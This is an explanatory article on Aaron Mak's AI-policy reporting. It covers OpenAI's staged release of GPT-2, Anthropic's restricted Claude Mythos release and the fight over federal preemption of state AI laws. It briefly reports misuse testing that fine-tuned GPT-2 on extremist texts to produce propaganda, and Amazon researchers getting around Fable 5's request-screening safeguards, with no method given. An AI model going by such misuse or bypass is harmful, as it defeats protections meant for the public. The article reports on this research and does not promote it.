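# Aaron Mak's reporting on AI policy and Silicon Valley influence

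## Aaron Mak's career and the publications behind the reporting

Aaron Mak is a technology reporter at Politico, a news organization that covers politics and policy from Washington. Mak previously covered technology for Slate, an online magazine. Two pieces matter most for AI policy. In 2019, Mak wrote for Slate about an AI company that withheld a text-generating program for fear of misuse. Nearly seven years later, Mak wrote for Politico about state and local officials who responded to President Donald Trump's order against state AI laws with their own plan.

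The two pieces appeared in very different publications. A Slate article usually has one author and a general readership, while a Politico newsletter is written by a team and goes largely to people who make policy or lobby over it. A byline therefore means something slightly different in each, and a reader who wants to know what Mak personally reported has to consider that difference first.

### What the dated record shows

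The earliest firm date in Mak's career is February 22, 2019, when Slate published his article *When Is Technology Too Dangerous to Release to the Public?* Mak (2019) used OpenAI's decision not to release the full version of its language model GPT-2 to raise the wider question of how to handle powerful AI models.

Another Slate piece, *Why Lawmakers Need to Regulate ICE's Use of Facial Recognition Tech* (July 2019), is an episode of the magazine's podcast If Then, in which Mak interviews Jake Laperruque about facial recognition in federal law enforcement. Laperruque was senior counsel at the Constitution Project, part of the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight. The conversation started from Washington Post reporting about officials at the FBI and at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). It would be a mistake to read the opinion in the title as Mak's, because it suits Laperruque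 at least as well and editors write the headlines at most magazines.

Mak's first dated appearance at Politico is an email address in the list of team contacts at the end of the November 20, 2025 issue of Morning Tech, Politico's weekday newsletter on technology policy. Judging by the dated work, Mak moved to Politico sometime between the summer of 2019 and the autumn of 2025, and may have had other employers in between.

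*A rulebook for the AI in your glasses* (Mak, 2026), the Politico piece that does carry Mak's byline, covers an AI plan for states from the NewDEAL Forum, a nonprofit whose members include state officials. NewDEAL reposted the item on its website under the date October 28, 2026, which is almost certainly wrong. The text calls Dorcey Applyrs the "Mayor-elect" of Albany, New York, an office Applyrs won in November 2025 and took up at the start of January 2026. It also treats Trump's order as already issued, though the order was still a draft on November 20, 2025. These details place the writing in the last weeks of 2025.

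Both Politico items are publicly available because organizations mentioned in them posted copies. NewDEAL posted the one about its own report, and the advocacy group Demand Progress hosts the November issue, which mentions it among the signers of a letter to Congress. Politico sends much of its technology coverage to paying subscribers, so the Politico work by Mak that nonsubscribers can easily read leans toward pieces that some group had a reason to keep. Two or three items are also weak evidence of what a reporter usually covers, let alone how he covers it.

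### Slate and Future Tense

Slate covers current affairs, politics and culture for a general audience. Michael Kinsley founded it in 1996 with backing from Microsoft, and the Washington Post Company, now Graham Holdings, bought it in 2004. It earns money from advertising and from readers. Members of its Slate Plus program, for instance, got If Then without ads.

In 2019 Slate published part of its writing on technology through Future Tense, a channel it ran with Arizona State University and New America, a nonpartisan think tank in Washington. According to ASU News' *Future Tense* (2020), Joel Garreau joined the university as a research professor in 2010 while also belonging to New America's fellowship program, and noticed that the two institutions thought about innovation in much the same way. He suggested working together to Andres Martinez, who led the fellowship program. New America happened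 to be in talks with Slate already, and the three became partners.

Martinez, later the channel's editorial director, told ASU News that the aim was to get longer-range thinking about technology into "the Washington echo-chamber". The project focused more on governing technology than on gadgets. Slate's *What Is Future Tense?* (2012) sets aside the latest consumer devices in favor of robotics, synthetic biology, space exploration and other technologies with slower and larger effects. It also asks whether technology can be governed democratically and ethically. The partners published daily commentary on Slate and held public events with scientists, policymakers and journalists. Guests at one event in Washington discussed what law would apply to settlements on Mars. From 2016, the project also included a series of commissioned short stories about problems that new technology might bring.

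The question in Mak's GPT-2 headline fits that setting. It is about who should make decisions about a technology that most readers had never used, and it was raised before any lawmaker had proposed a rule.

Institutions funded Future Tense. The University of Minnesota's *Future Tense* project record lists a $250,000 award from the Nathan Cummings Foundation for the year from February 2010, with Gary Marchant of Arizona State as principal investigator. By early 2020, ASU News counted 120 Arizona State faculty members and graduate students among the contributors. Because the university helped run the channel and supplied many of its writers, it had a mild interest in how the channel looked, but it's hard to see what it would have gained from any particular position on GPT-2.

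The people who run Future Tense now present it as a project of Arizona State University, and their website no longer mentions Slate or New America as partners.

### Two camps and the question of preemption

Between Mak's Slate work and the Politico items, AI went from a subject for forward-looking magazines to one for lobbyists and campaign donors. Accounts of the fight over AI policy in Washington commonly describe two camps. AI safety advocates want rules or tests for advanced AI because they fear it could cause severe harm, including loss of human control. Accelerationists want companies to develop and deploy AI quickly, with few legal limits, and often argue that the alternative is to lose to China. The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the technology industry, says the safety camp's influence peaked in 2023 and policy then swung quickly toward deregulation. It cites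 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who told Congress that regulation was "essential" and within fifteen months was lobbying against what the institute calls a minor safety provision.

Altman's case also shows that the labels fit loosely, because companies and people move between the camps or belong to both. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) recounts how the leaders of all the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation in September 2026, and Trump answered that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers. Hashim, who edits the newsletter that published the article, argues openly that Trump is wrong. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported the accelerationist reading of the same events. The new calls for reform had followed the resignation of a researcher,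 Jacob Coxon, from the AI company Anthropic, which set them off. Sacks, a venture capitalist who has served as Trump's adviser on AI, suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation.

A story that frames the debate as safety against speed leaves out some of the most active participants, or puts them on a side they would not choose. The AI Now Institute, for example, wants much more regulation but complains that talk of existential risk has drawn attention away from harms that companies are causing now. Labor unions and consumer groups often take a similar view.

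Campaign spending has still deepened the division. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and one of the three leaders of the NewDEAL task force in Mak's item, ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. *The New York Democratic Primaries Are Also a Battleground* (Yildirim, 2026) described Bores as a divisive figure for Silicon Valley and reported that outside groups had spent more than $40 million on the race, including over $26 million on advertising. The race had eight candidates, several of them well known, so these sums are an upper limit on spending motivated by AI.

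The main legal question here is preemption, meaning federal action that overrides state laws on a subject or bars states from making them. Congress can write national rules that replace the states' rules, or it can forbid states to act without putting anything in their place. Much of the argument depends on which of these is proposed. In *For Saudi Arabia, data centers are the new oil*, from the Morning Tech issue of November 20, 2025, Miller (2025) noted that Democrats were wary of preempting states while no federal rules existed. That is an objection to the second approach, but not necessarily to the first. A year later, in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) described a rush of competing federal bills before the midterm elections and a fear among Democrats that Republicans would push through their own bill in the weeks before the new Congress sat.

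### How Politico makes Morning Tech

The same November issue is a good example of how the newsletter is put together. Its title and lead item concern Saudi Arabia's purchases of American AI technology. Items on the White House and Congress follow, then a plug for Politico's technology podcast, job changes at technology companies and trade bodies, a few one-line links, and a timetable of the day's hearings and panel discussions. The news about AI law, a draft of Trump's order against state regulation, appears in the middle under a separate heading.

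Gabby Miller has the byline, followed by a line of thanks to five colleagues for their help: Alfred Ng, Cheyenne Haslett, Benjamin Guggenheim, Brendan Bordelon and Christine Mui. According to the individual items, Bordelon and Mui obtained the draft order, Guggenheim spoke to an anonymous source close to the House Republican leadership, and Haslett interviewed two think-tank experts for the Saudi item. None of the items describes Ng's contribution.

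Mak's name appears only in the list of contacts for tips and comments, which doesn't reliably show who worked on an issue. Three of the five helpers (Haslett, Guggenheim and Mui) aren't on it, and five of the eight people on it have no credit for the day's contents. The list also includes editors. Steve Heuser, listed first, is Politico's global technology editor, according to Silicon Flatirons' *Steve Heuser* profile. Politico hired Nate Robson, listed second, as a deputy editor for its technology team, according to a staff memo that Talking Biz News published. The list is evidence that Mak belonged to the team in November 2025, but not that Mak wrote or reported any of that issue, including the item on the draft order.

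The item that does carry Mak's name calls for some of the same caution. Its title is about AI in eyeglasses, but the text that NewDEAL reposted has nothing to do with eyeglasses. Most likely, the title belonged to a whole issue of the newsletter and NewDEAL copied only the part about itself. In that case, Mak was the lead author of the issue, and colleagues may have contributed to any of its items, as they did to Miller's. The byline is still good reason to treat the item as Mak's work, though it is weaker evidence than a byline on a single article.

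The main author also changes over the years. Cristiano Lima once had the job and later wrote a similar newsletter for The Washington Post, according to Silicon Flatirons' *Cristiano Lima* profile. Politico's second technology newsletter, Digital Future Daily, focuses more on emerging technologies and their longer-term consequences and less on the day's business in Congress. Its subject matter is closer than the first newsletter's to that of Future Tense, which Slate produced with its partners.

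### Who paid for the November issue

The Don't Break What Works project presented the issue, according to a line near the top, and ran advertisements further down against the App Store Freedom Act, a bill in Congress that would make app store operators open their stores to outside apps and payment systems. In the ads, the project argues that the bill would let in malware and fraud and weaken parental controls, and that Congress should reject it. The project belongs to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, according to a disclosure in each ad.

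An advertisement like that makes sense only if it reaches people who can act on it, such as congressional aides who work on technology. Few members of the public have heard of the App Store Freedom Act, and fewer could do anything about it. The rest of the issue suggests the same readership, since anyone who wants to know what time a House subcommittee will discuss export controls on chipmaking tools probably has a professional reason. Politico earns money from these readers through subscriptions to Politico Pro, its service for policy professionals, and from organizations that pay to reach them.

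None of this is evidence that the trade group influenced the reporting. The issue's news items do not mention the app store bill, and one covers a proposal that many technology companies would dislike, from Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly, to make platforms liable for harm caused by their recommendation algorithms. On preemption, Miller quoted Trump and noted support from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the head of a consumer electronics trade group, then gave a separate item to a letter from more than 250 organizations on the other side. The suspicion that a clever sponsor would want coverage to look balanced could be raised about any issue, so it isn't evidence of influence. Evidence would be an editor's instruction, a dropped story, or a consistent difference between sponsored and unsponsored issues, and a single issue can't show such a difference. Mak has no credit in this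 issue, and the advertisement has no bearing on the reporting under Mak's own name.

The readership probably affects the coverage more than the sponsor does. A newsletter for people who work on legislation will naturally focus on whether a measure can pass. That morning's coverage of preemption in Congress explained in some detail which committee leaders would have to agree before preemption could be added to the annual defense bill, but included little about what the threatened state laws required.

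## The 2019 Slate article on whether OpenAI should withhold GPT-2

OpenAI, then a nonprofit AI laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, but declined to publish most of it. The press ran alarmed headlines, and many researchers replied that the alarm was overdone. Mak's Slate article, published eight days after the announcement, contrasted the headlines with the researchers' doubts.

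### What OpenAI built and what it held back

GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text. It can continue a prompt for a page or more by adding each predicted word to the text and predicting again. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages linked in Reddit posts that other users had liked. The full version has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than ten times as many as its predecessor.

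GPT-2's results were good but uneven. OpenAI estimated in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that about half the samples were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, and warned that the model could perform poorly on technical subjects. GPT-2 also sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

OpenAI published a paper and a version of GPT-2 about a twelfth the size of the full model. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam and abuse. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today," and conceded that some researchers could already reproduce the model. It hoped to allow time for discussion and reduce the number of groups copying the work at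 the start.

That is much milder than "too dangerous to release," the phrase that stuck. Researchers in a Verge report, which The Lowdown Blog (2019) reposted, thought that explaining new technology to the public was an even harder problem than deciding what to publish. Headlines kept the same tone into August, when MIT Technology Review published *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

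### Frederking, Bau and Bowers

Mak quoted three people on whether OpenAI had done the right thing. Robert Frederking, who researches language technology at Carnegie Mellon University, thought an embargo would achieve little because others could rebuild the model. David Bau, then a researcher at MIT, thought the pause was useful as a signal. John Bowers, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wanted to weigh the drawbacks and benefits of each kind of technology. He would release text generators but hold back tools for making deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people.

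Frederking and Bau can both be right, because a pause may fail to stop anyone from obtaining a model and still change what other laboratories do before they publish. But Bau's argument depends on those laboratories taking the signal seriously, and a laboratory that suspects a publicity stunt probably won't.

Bowers's approach sounds the most sensible but is the hardest to apply, since in February 2019 nobody had good estimates of the harms or the benefits. He and OpenAI apparently agreed about deepfake tools, but OpenAI disputed his distinction between deepfakes and text. Its policy director had told The Verge that GPT-2 resembled the face-swapping programs behind deepfakes, which their makers released as open source and people soon used to make pornography of others without their consent. Miles Brundage, also of OpenAI, added that a full release would be "irreversible."

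### The published arguments

The sharpest criticism of OpenAI concerned its phrase "responsible disclosure." The phrase comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, called the analogy misplaced because no vendor could fix the problem of believable fake text and OpenAI had set no date for publication. If society as a whole is vulnerable, then society needs the information. This criticism seems largely correct, although OpenAI had at least promised to discuss its strategy publicly again after six months.

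Others questioned OpenAI's motive. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) described the theory that OpenAI withheld the model to attract sensational coverage, and noted that the company had given journalists access to it. Giving them access is consistent with that theory, but also with a sincere wish to inform the public about a risk. Lawfare recounted that some critics said OpenAI had betrayed its mission and should rename itself "ClosedAI."

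The online magazine The Gradient published an essay on each side. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* placed GPT-2 in a series of models, including Google's BERT, that researchers had been adapting to new tasks. Researchers outside OpenAI could not adapt GPT-2 without access to the model. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* based its case on how large an advance GPT-2 was. On LAMBADA, a test of how well a system predicts a word that depends on a long preceding passage, GPT-2 scored a perplexity of 8.6, compared with the previous record of 99. Lower perplexity is better, and people score about 1 to 2.

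Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, took the risks seriously, though he reported that most researchers had reacted badly. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), he wrote that the hard part of a new technology is usually showing that a problem can be solved. This point is a good reason to worry about GPT-2, but it also weakens the case for withholding it, because the announcement had already shown that the method worked.

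### The comparison with encryption

Mak cited the 1990s fight over encryption as a precedent. In 1991 Joe Biden, then a senator, introduced a crime bill with a clause on government access to private messages. The programmer Phil Zimmermann responded by writing PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free encryption program that spread quickly.

The Slate article mistakenly describes Biden's bill as "mandating" back doors, which are built-in ways for the government to read messages. The clause, which EFF keeps online, begins "It is the sense of Congress," a phrase used to express an opinion without legal force. According to the explanation in the Congressional Record, the section "would not amend existing wiretap laws" and merely "encourages" manufacturers to cooperate. The error is easy to make because the same clause says that providers "shall ensure" access. Zimmermann called the clause a "non-binding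 resolution" in a court declaration that EFF hosts. EFF's *Senate Anti-Encryption Bill Withdrawn* (1991) announced on June 7 that the replacement bill no longer contained it.

With that correction, the episode is an odd precedent for an embargo, because a nonbinding clause alarmed one programmer enough to publish software that no government could take back. Brookings describes this as Biden accidentally helping people send private email. At most, it suggests that a warning about GPT-2 could provoke the release it was meant to prevent, which is a bigger problem for Bau's argument than for Frederking's.

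Export controls are a closer parallel, because they had legal force. Mak cites the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), which notes that many advanced industrial countries, including the United States, restricted exports of encryption. The 1990s debate was about what access governments should have to encrypted data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001). But in that debate programmers wanted to publish and officials objected, whereas in 2019 OpenAI held back its own work without any official asking it to.

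The larger difference is in how the two spread. PGP was a small program that ran on an ordinary computer and relied on a mathematical breakthrough from more than a decade before. Anyone could copy it, and a skilled programmer could write another. A language model is just as easy to copy once somebody publishes the file. Until then, a rival has to collect the data and pay for a great deal of computing, so an embargo on a large model can cause a real delay where an embargo on PGP could not. The length of the delay depends on the price of computing, which was falling, and on who was willing to give it away. *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's thesis on the GPT-2 decision, has a section on free computing power for people who wanted to replicate the model.

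### The staged release and the attempts to copy GPT-2

OpenAI published the rest of GPT-2 over nine months. In May it named this method "staged release," meaning gradually publishing a family of models, with time after each step to study the effects.

| 2019 | Parameters | Published or reported at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Research paper and code for producing text |
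| May | 355 million | Samples from all four sizes, to help train detectors |
| August | 774 million | Legal agreement for sharing models with researchers |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion | Detection program and final report |

OpenAI originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. The November date comes from Synced (2019).

Frederking's prediction was largely right. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done.

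Bau's did fairly well too. OpenAI's final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), lists several laboratories that took similar precautions. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their text generator GROVER in steps, and Hugging Face kept some models private. OpenAI was not a neutral judge of its own influence, but Leahy's reversal is good evidence that the norm had some force. Still, staged release depends on coordination, as Shevlane puts it, and the Brown release shows that one unwilling group was enough to defeat it.

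OpenAI found a lot of potential for misuse of GPT-2 but almost no actual misuse. Its staff watched forums where people had organized disinformation and hate campaigns. They saw some talk of misusing the model, mostly from people with little technical understanding, and the talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed this talk to media attention, so the warning seems to have given some people the idea. They admitted that they could not observe governments and skilled criminal groups nearly as well.

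OpenAI's research partners tested how GPT-2 could be misused. A center at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained it further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and got usable propaganda for each. Researchers at Cornell University had people rate the credibility of its news stories on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small difference between the last two as a reason to publish the full model, since it would add little to what was already public. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but the company had suggested in August that a detector in actual use would need 99.9% or better.

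OpenAI's November 2019 conclusion that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI published it on the day of the full release, so it could only describe the smaller versions and other people's copies. The same result would be expected whether the precaution had worked or there had been little danger to begin with, and there is no way to observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February.

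### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Three of the seven people who wrote OpenAI's February announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic similarly decided to withhold a far more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to eleven partner organizations and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software.

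EFF's 2019 objection doesn't apply to this decision, because this time there were vendors to warn. One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years, and its maintainers could fix it. By June 2, when Anthropic published *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations. A few months' delay is worth much more when somebody can use it to fix flaws. The software developer Simon Willison, who has no stake in the company's announcement, said the restriction "sounds necessary".

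Some people again suspected hype. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported in May that some security specialists found the reaction overblown, and Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) cited outside tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber did as well as Mythos. This time the model's capabilities could be measured. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploiting known flaws, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the comparisons that showed a tie had used an early version of Mythos, or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

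Epoch AI was much less sure about Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws. Discoveries at 21 large organizations rose sharply in April and May, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search. In curl, a heavily audited program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The charge of exaggeration therefore has some merit for discovery but very little for exploitation.

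Frederking's argument applied almost unchanged in 2026, and Anthropic itself made it when it wrote that such abilities would soon spread. By late June, Uren (2026) was reporting in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) no longer believed anyone could confine these abilities to well-meaning users. The argument had been a reason to think withholding pointless in 2019, but in 2026 it was a reason to hurry with the repairs.

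Anthropic itself withheld general access for two months. On June 9 it released a model of the same class to everyone, as its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes. Separate AI systems screen requests to Fable 5 and pass those about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected this to happen in less than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 is the same model with some of those safeguards removed, for vetted partners. Bowers wanted to sort technologies into those to release and those to hold back, and Anthropic could now sort individual requests to a single model in a similar way.

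It could do so because Fable 5 runs on computers that Anthropic controls or rents, whereas OpenAI was deciding in 2019 whether to publish GPT-2 as a file. Solaiman and colleagues worried at the time that a simple public interface would let unskilled people misuse language models. By 2026, public interfaces were the main way to prevent such misuse.

It also meant that Brundage's point about irreversibility no longer applied. On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model under export controls, the same kind of law it had once applied to encryption. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the ban to a report by Amazon researchers who had got around the safeguards, although Anthropic found that weaker models could spot the same flaws. The government lifted the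 controls on June 30, and access returned the next day. Nobody could have shut off PGP this way, and a company can shut off a model only while its file stays private. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked in 2022, 12 days after its maker first offered it online.

The 2019 debate did not settle who should choose who gets early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report, proposed a neutral board, partly because auditors picked by a developer may fear losing access if they publish something unflattering. Anthropic suggested in April 2026 that an independent body might eventually take over its security work. In October, Anthropic was still running the program itself, and security teams could apply for three levels of access.

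## Politico's coverage of the fight over state AI laws

Republicans in Congress first tried to stop states from regulating AI by attaching a moratorium, a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, to Trump's tax and spending bill in the spring of 2025. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. The opposition was less firm than that margin suggests, since Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. On December 11 Cruz stood by in the Oval Office as Trump displayed a signed order with much the same aim, as shown in a photograph published with *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026).

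The moratorium would have removed most state regulation written specifically for AI and "replaced it with nothing," according to *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* by LawAI, a legal research institute. LawAI expected that any new moratorium would have a chance in Congress only if it came with real federal rules.

Trump tried again on November 18, asking Congress to put preemption into the annual defense bill. In Morning Tech two days later, Miller quoted a person familiar with the talks who found it "hard to see this coming together." Miller also noted that two advocacy groups were still asking House Majority Leader Steve Scalise to release the proposed text. By December 5, lawmakers had kept preemption out of the bill and the White House was again considering an executive order, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025).

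Politico's readers already knew roughly what that order would contain, because Brendan Bordelon and Christine Mui had obtained a draft in November. The draft set up an "AI Litigation Task Force" in the Justice Department to challenge state laws, gave the commerce secretary 90 days to publish a review of "onerous" ones, and restricted federal broadband money for states with strict rules. A White House official told Politico that any discussion of an order was speculation until it was officially announced. The signed text in the Federal Register (2025) includes the same task force, 90-day deadline and word "onerous," so Politico's report was largely accurate. Bordelon and Mui's documents pointed to a signing as early as November 21, but Trump signed three weeks later, possibly because the White House wanted to see what Congress would do first.

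An executive order "can't wipe out enacted state laws," Pat Garofalo of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate power, pointed out in *Trump Administration Attempts to Bully States on Behalf of Big Tech* (2025). Trump can have federal lawyers sue the states and can make grants harder to get, and either threat might deter legislators from passing new laws. But to preempt state laws, he still needed Congress or the courts. In a framework published on March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state laws that "impose undue burdens," according to Mondaq's *What President Trump’s AI Executive Order 14365 Means for Employers*.

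### Preemption in Congress in 2026

Some of the proposals that followed had support from both parties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. More than 130 groups asked congressional leaders to reject it because they believed it would stop states from regulating AI, according to the Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*. In September, Cruz was negotiating an AI safety bill with Republican John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. People close to the talks thought the bill was the only realistic chance for such a law before the midterm elections, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

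The senators did not reach a deal in time. On October 9, Hashim and Irwin thought Thune and Klobuchar were far from one, and named the senators' bill and Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act as bills that Republicans might push through after the elections. Congress had not preempted state AI laws at that point. Democrats then won the midterms, which leaves Republicans only until January to pass a bill on their own terms.

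### What Mak reported about the NewDEAL plan

In a one-paragraph item under his byline, Mak reported that the NewDEAL Forum wanted local governments to use AI responsibly, and described its appeal as "a rebuke to President Donald Trump's executive order." The group's AI task force, led by Alex Bores, Dorcey Applyrs and Matt Mahan, had written a report, *The Future of Government with AI*, and shared it exclusively with the Morning Tech team. Mak listed three of its recommended uses for AI: streamlining permits, easing traffic and preventing wildfires.

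Mak almost certainly wrote the item in the three weeks after Trump signed the order, despite the October 2026 date on NewDEAL's page. Route Fifty, a news site about state and local government, was already describing the report as new in January in *Leaders have ‘urgent responsibility’ on AI regulation and use, report says* (2026), and NewDEAL could hardly have offered Politico an exclusive on it nine months later.

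Route Fifty's much longer account describes a plan mainly to help governments use AI well. The task force wanted agencies to work with technology providers, design systems around their users, and run small pilots before expanding. It praised New Hampshire and Maryland for using AI to get public benefits to people faster. Health care and education were at a much earlier stage. The task force also wanted governments to train their employees and involve them in designing the systems. It listed obstacles such as tight budgets, poor data skills and staff who resist change.

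In a smaller part of the plan, the task force called for safeguards against deepfakes and for consumer protections that would leave decisions about critical services to humans. It also praised states that were "advancing thoughtful approaches" to frontier models, the most powerful AI systems.

### Whether "rebuke" is the right word

NewDEAL launched the task force in July 2024, seventeen months before Trump's order. Joe Biden was president then, and NewDEAL Forum's *NewDEAL Leaders to Co-Chair AI Task Force* describes the task force's work partly as a complement to Biden's order on AI. NewDEAL calls the 2025 document the task force's "culminating report." The task force may have revised the text when the White House draft leaked in November, but NewDEAL can't have planned the project as an answer to Trump.

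The larger problem is that the recommendations Mak listed don't conflict with the order. Trump was trying to stop states from regulating AI, and has no apparent objection to cities using it to issue building permits. Mak quoted a warning to governments not to "focus solely on regulation," which a Trump administration official could have written.

The word has some merit, though. The task force wrote of "unpredictable federal action around AI regulation" and said state and local leaders had an "urgent responsibility" to set an example in governing AI. Its praise for frontier-model laws also mattered more after December 11, when Trump told the commerce secretary to identify state laws that might force AI developers to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. Frontier-model laws consist largely of disclosure and reporting requirements, so anyone who endorsed them that month was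 at least implicitly disagreeing with the president.

Others were rebuking Trump outright at the time. Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina called his executive order "flawed, harmful, and unconstitutional" in a statement her office published on December 12, 2025. A week later, five national associations of state and local governments issued a joint response, reproduced in NASCIO's *Joint Statement on the Presidential Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025), that began by defending the bipartisan laws their members had passed. Even Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, had objected, according to the *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025) of December 17. NewDEAL's report, by contrast, was a guide to using AI, though it also assumed states would keep regulating it.

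"Rebuke" is therefore too strong for the document as a whole, though readers could tell that from the item because Mak reported what the plan recommended. Mak did not attribute the word to anyone. NewDEAL may have presented the report to Politico as a rebuke, or an editor may have wanted to connect it to the week's news, but nothing in the item shows which.

Mak also left out some useful context. NewDEAL describes itself as a "center-left network" of elected officials, and its newsletter offers ideas about how Democrats govern. Mak called it "a nonprofit that counts state officials among its ranks," which is accurate but makes its disagreement with a Republican president sound more surprising than it was. Mak didn't mention that Bores was running for Congress either, although many Morning Tech readers would have known.

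### What each side gains from an exclusive

NewDEAL gained the attention of people who write and influence laws. A report on local government and AI is unlikely to make news in a week when the president signs an order on the same subject, but offering it to one outlet first gives that outlet a reason to run it. The group could then show the item to members and donors, as it did by reposting it.

Politico only had to read a document to get a small piece of news that its competitors didn't have. Its subscribers pay to hear about things early, and a steady supply of such items makes the newsletter worth opening every morning. But the coverage is somewhat less independent, because a reporter has few outsiders to ask about an unpublished report, and Mak's paragraph quotes only the report.

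The "First in MT" item in Miller's November issue worked in much the same way. Demand Progress had organized the letter against preemption, which more than 250 groups signed. Miller's item named some of the signers and quoted the letter, but it didn't quote anyone who disagreed. Demand Progress' announcement, *250+ Orgs to Congress*, also names the software maker Mozilla and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA as signers. Miller did report the other side's views elsewhere in the issue.

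The draft order was a different sort of exclusive from the NewDEAL report, which would have become public within days anyway. The White House would not confirm the draft, and publishing it gave opponents three weeks' notice of what Trump was planning. Whoever leaked it to Bordelon and Mui probably had a motive too, but a leaked government document is useful to readers regardless of the motive.

### Bores, the RAISE Act and Leading the Future

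Of the task force's three leaders, Bores had the most at stake in the argument over preemption. He and Andrew Gounardes, a New York state senator, wrote the RAISE Act to make developers of powerful AI models prepare safety plans and report incidents. Late in 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul crossed out the bill's text and substituted wording almost identical to SB 53, a safety law California had passed that year, people who had seen the document told Axios for another issue of *AI+ Government*. Hochul signed a revised version in December.

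The bill made Bores a target of Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants light regulation of AI. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. AI companies and investors launched Leading the Future in 2025 with $100 million, according to MFStrategies' *The Impact*. Its network later reported more than $140 million, according to the newsletter *From the Eddy*'s summary of an article in The Atlantic. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz helped found it, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a donor. The founders copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections.

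Anthropic has funded the other camp, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, a super PAC that supports AI safety, as Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reported in July 2026. The contest is therefore partly between AI companies, not only between the industry and its critics.

Bores chose to campaign on the issue. His campaign raised $2.2 million in 2025, and in February 2026 he published a plan for Congress that covered children's safety, deepfakes, data centers and jobs. Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026) described this as a bet that support for AI rules would help him. National polls gave him some reason to expect that it would. A survey Hashim and colleagues cited in September found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity."

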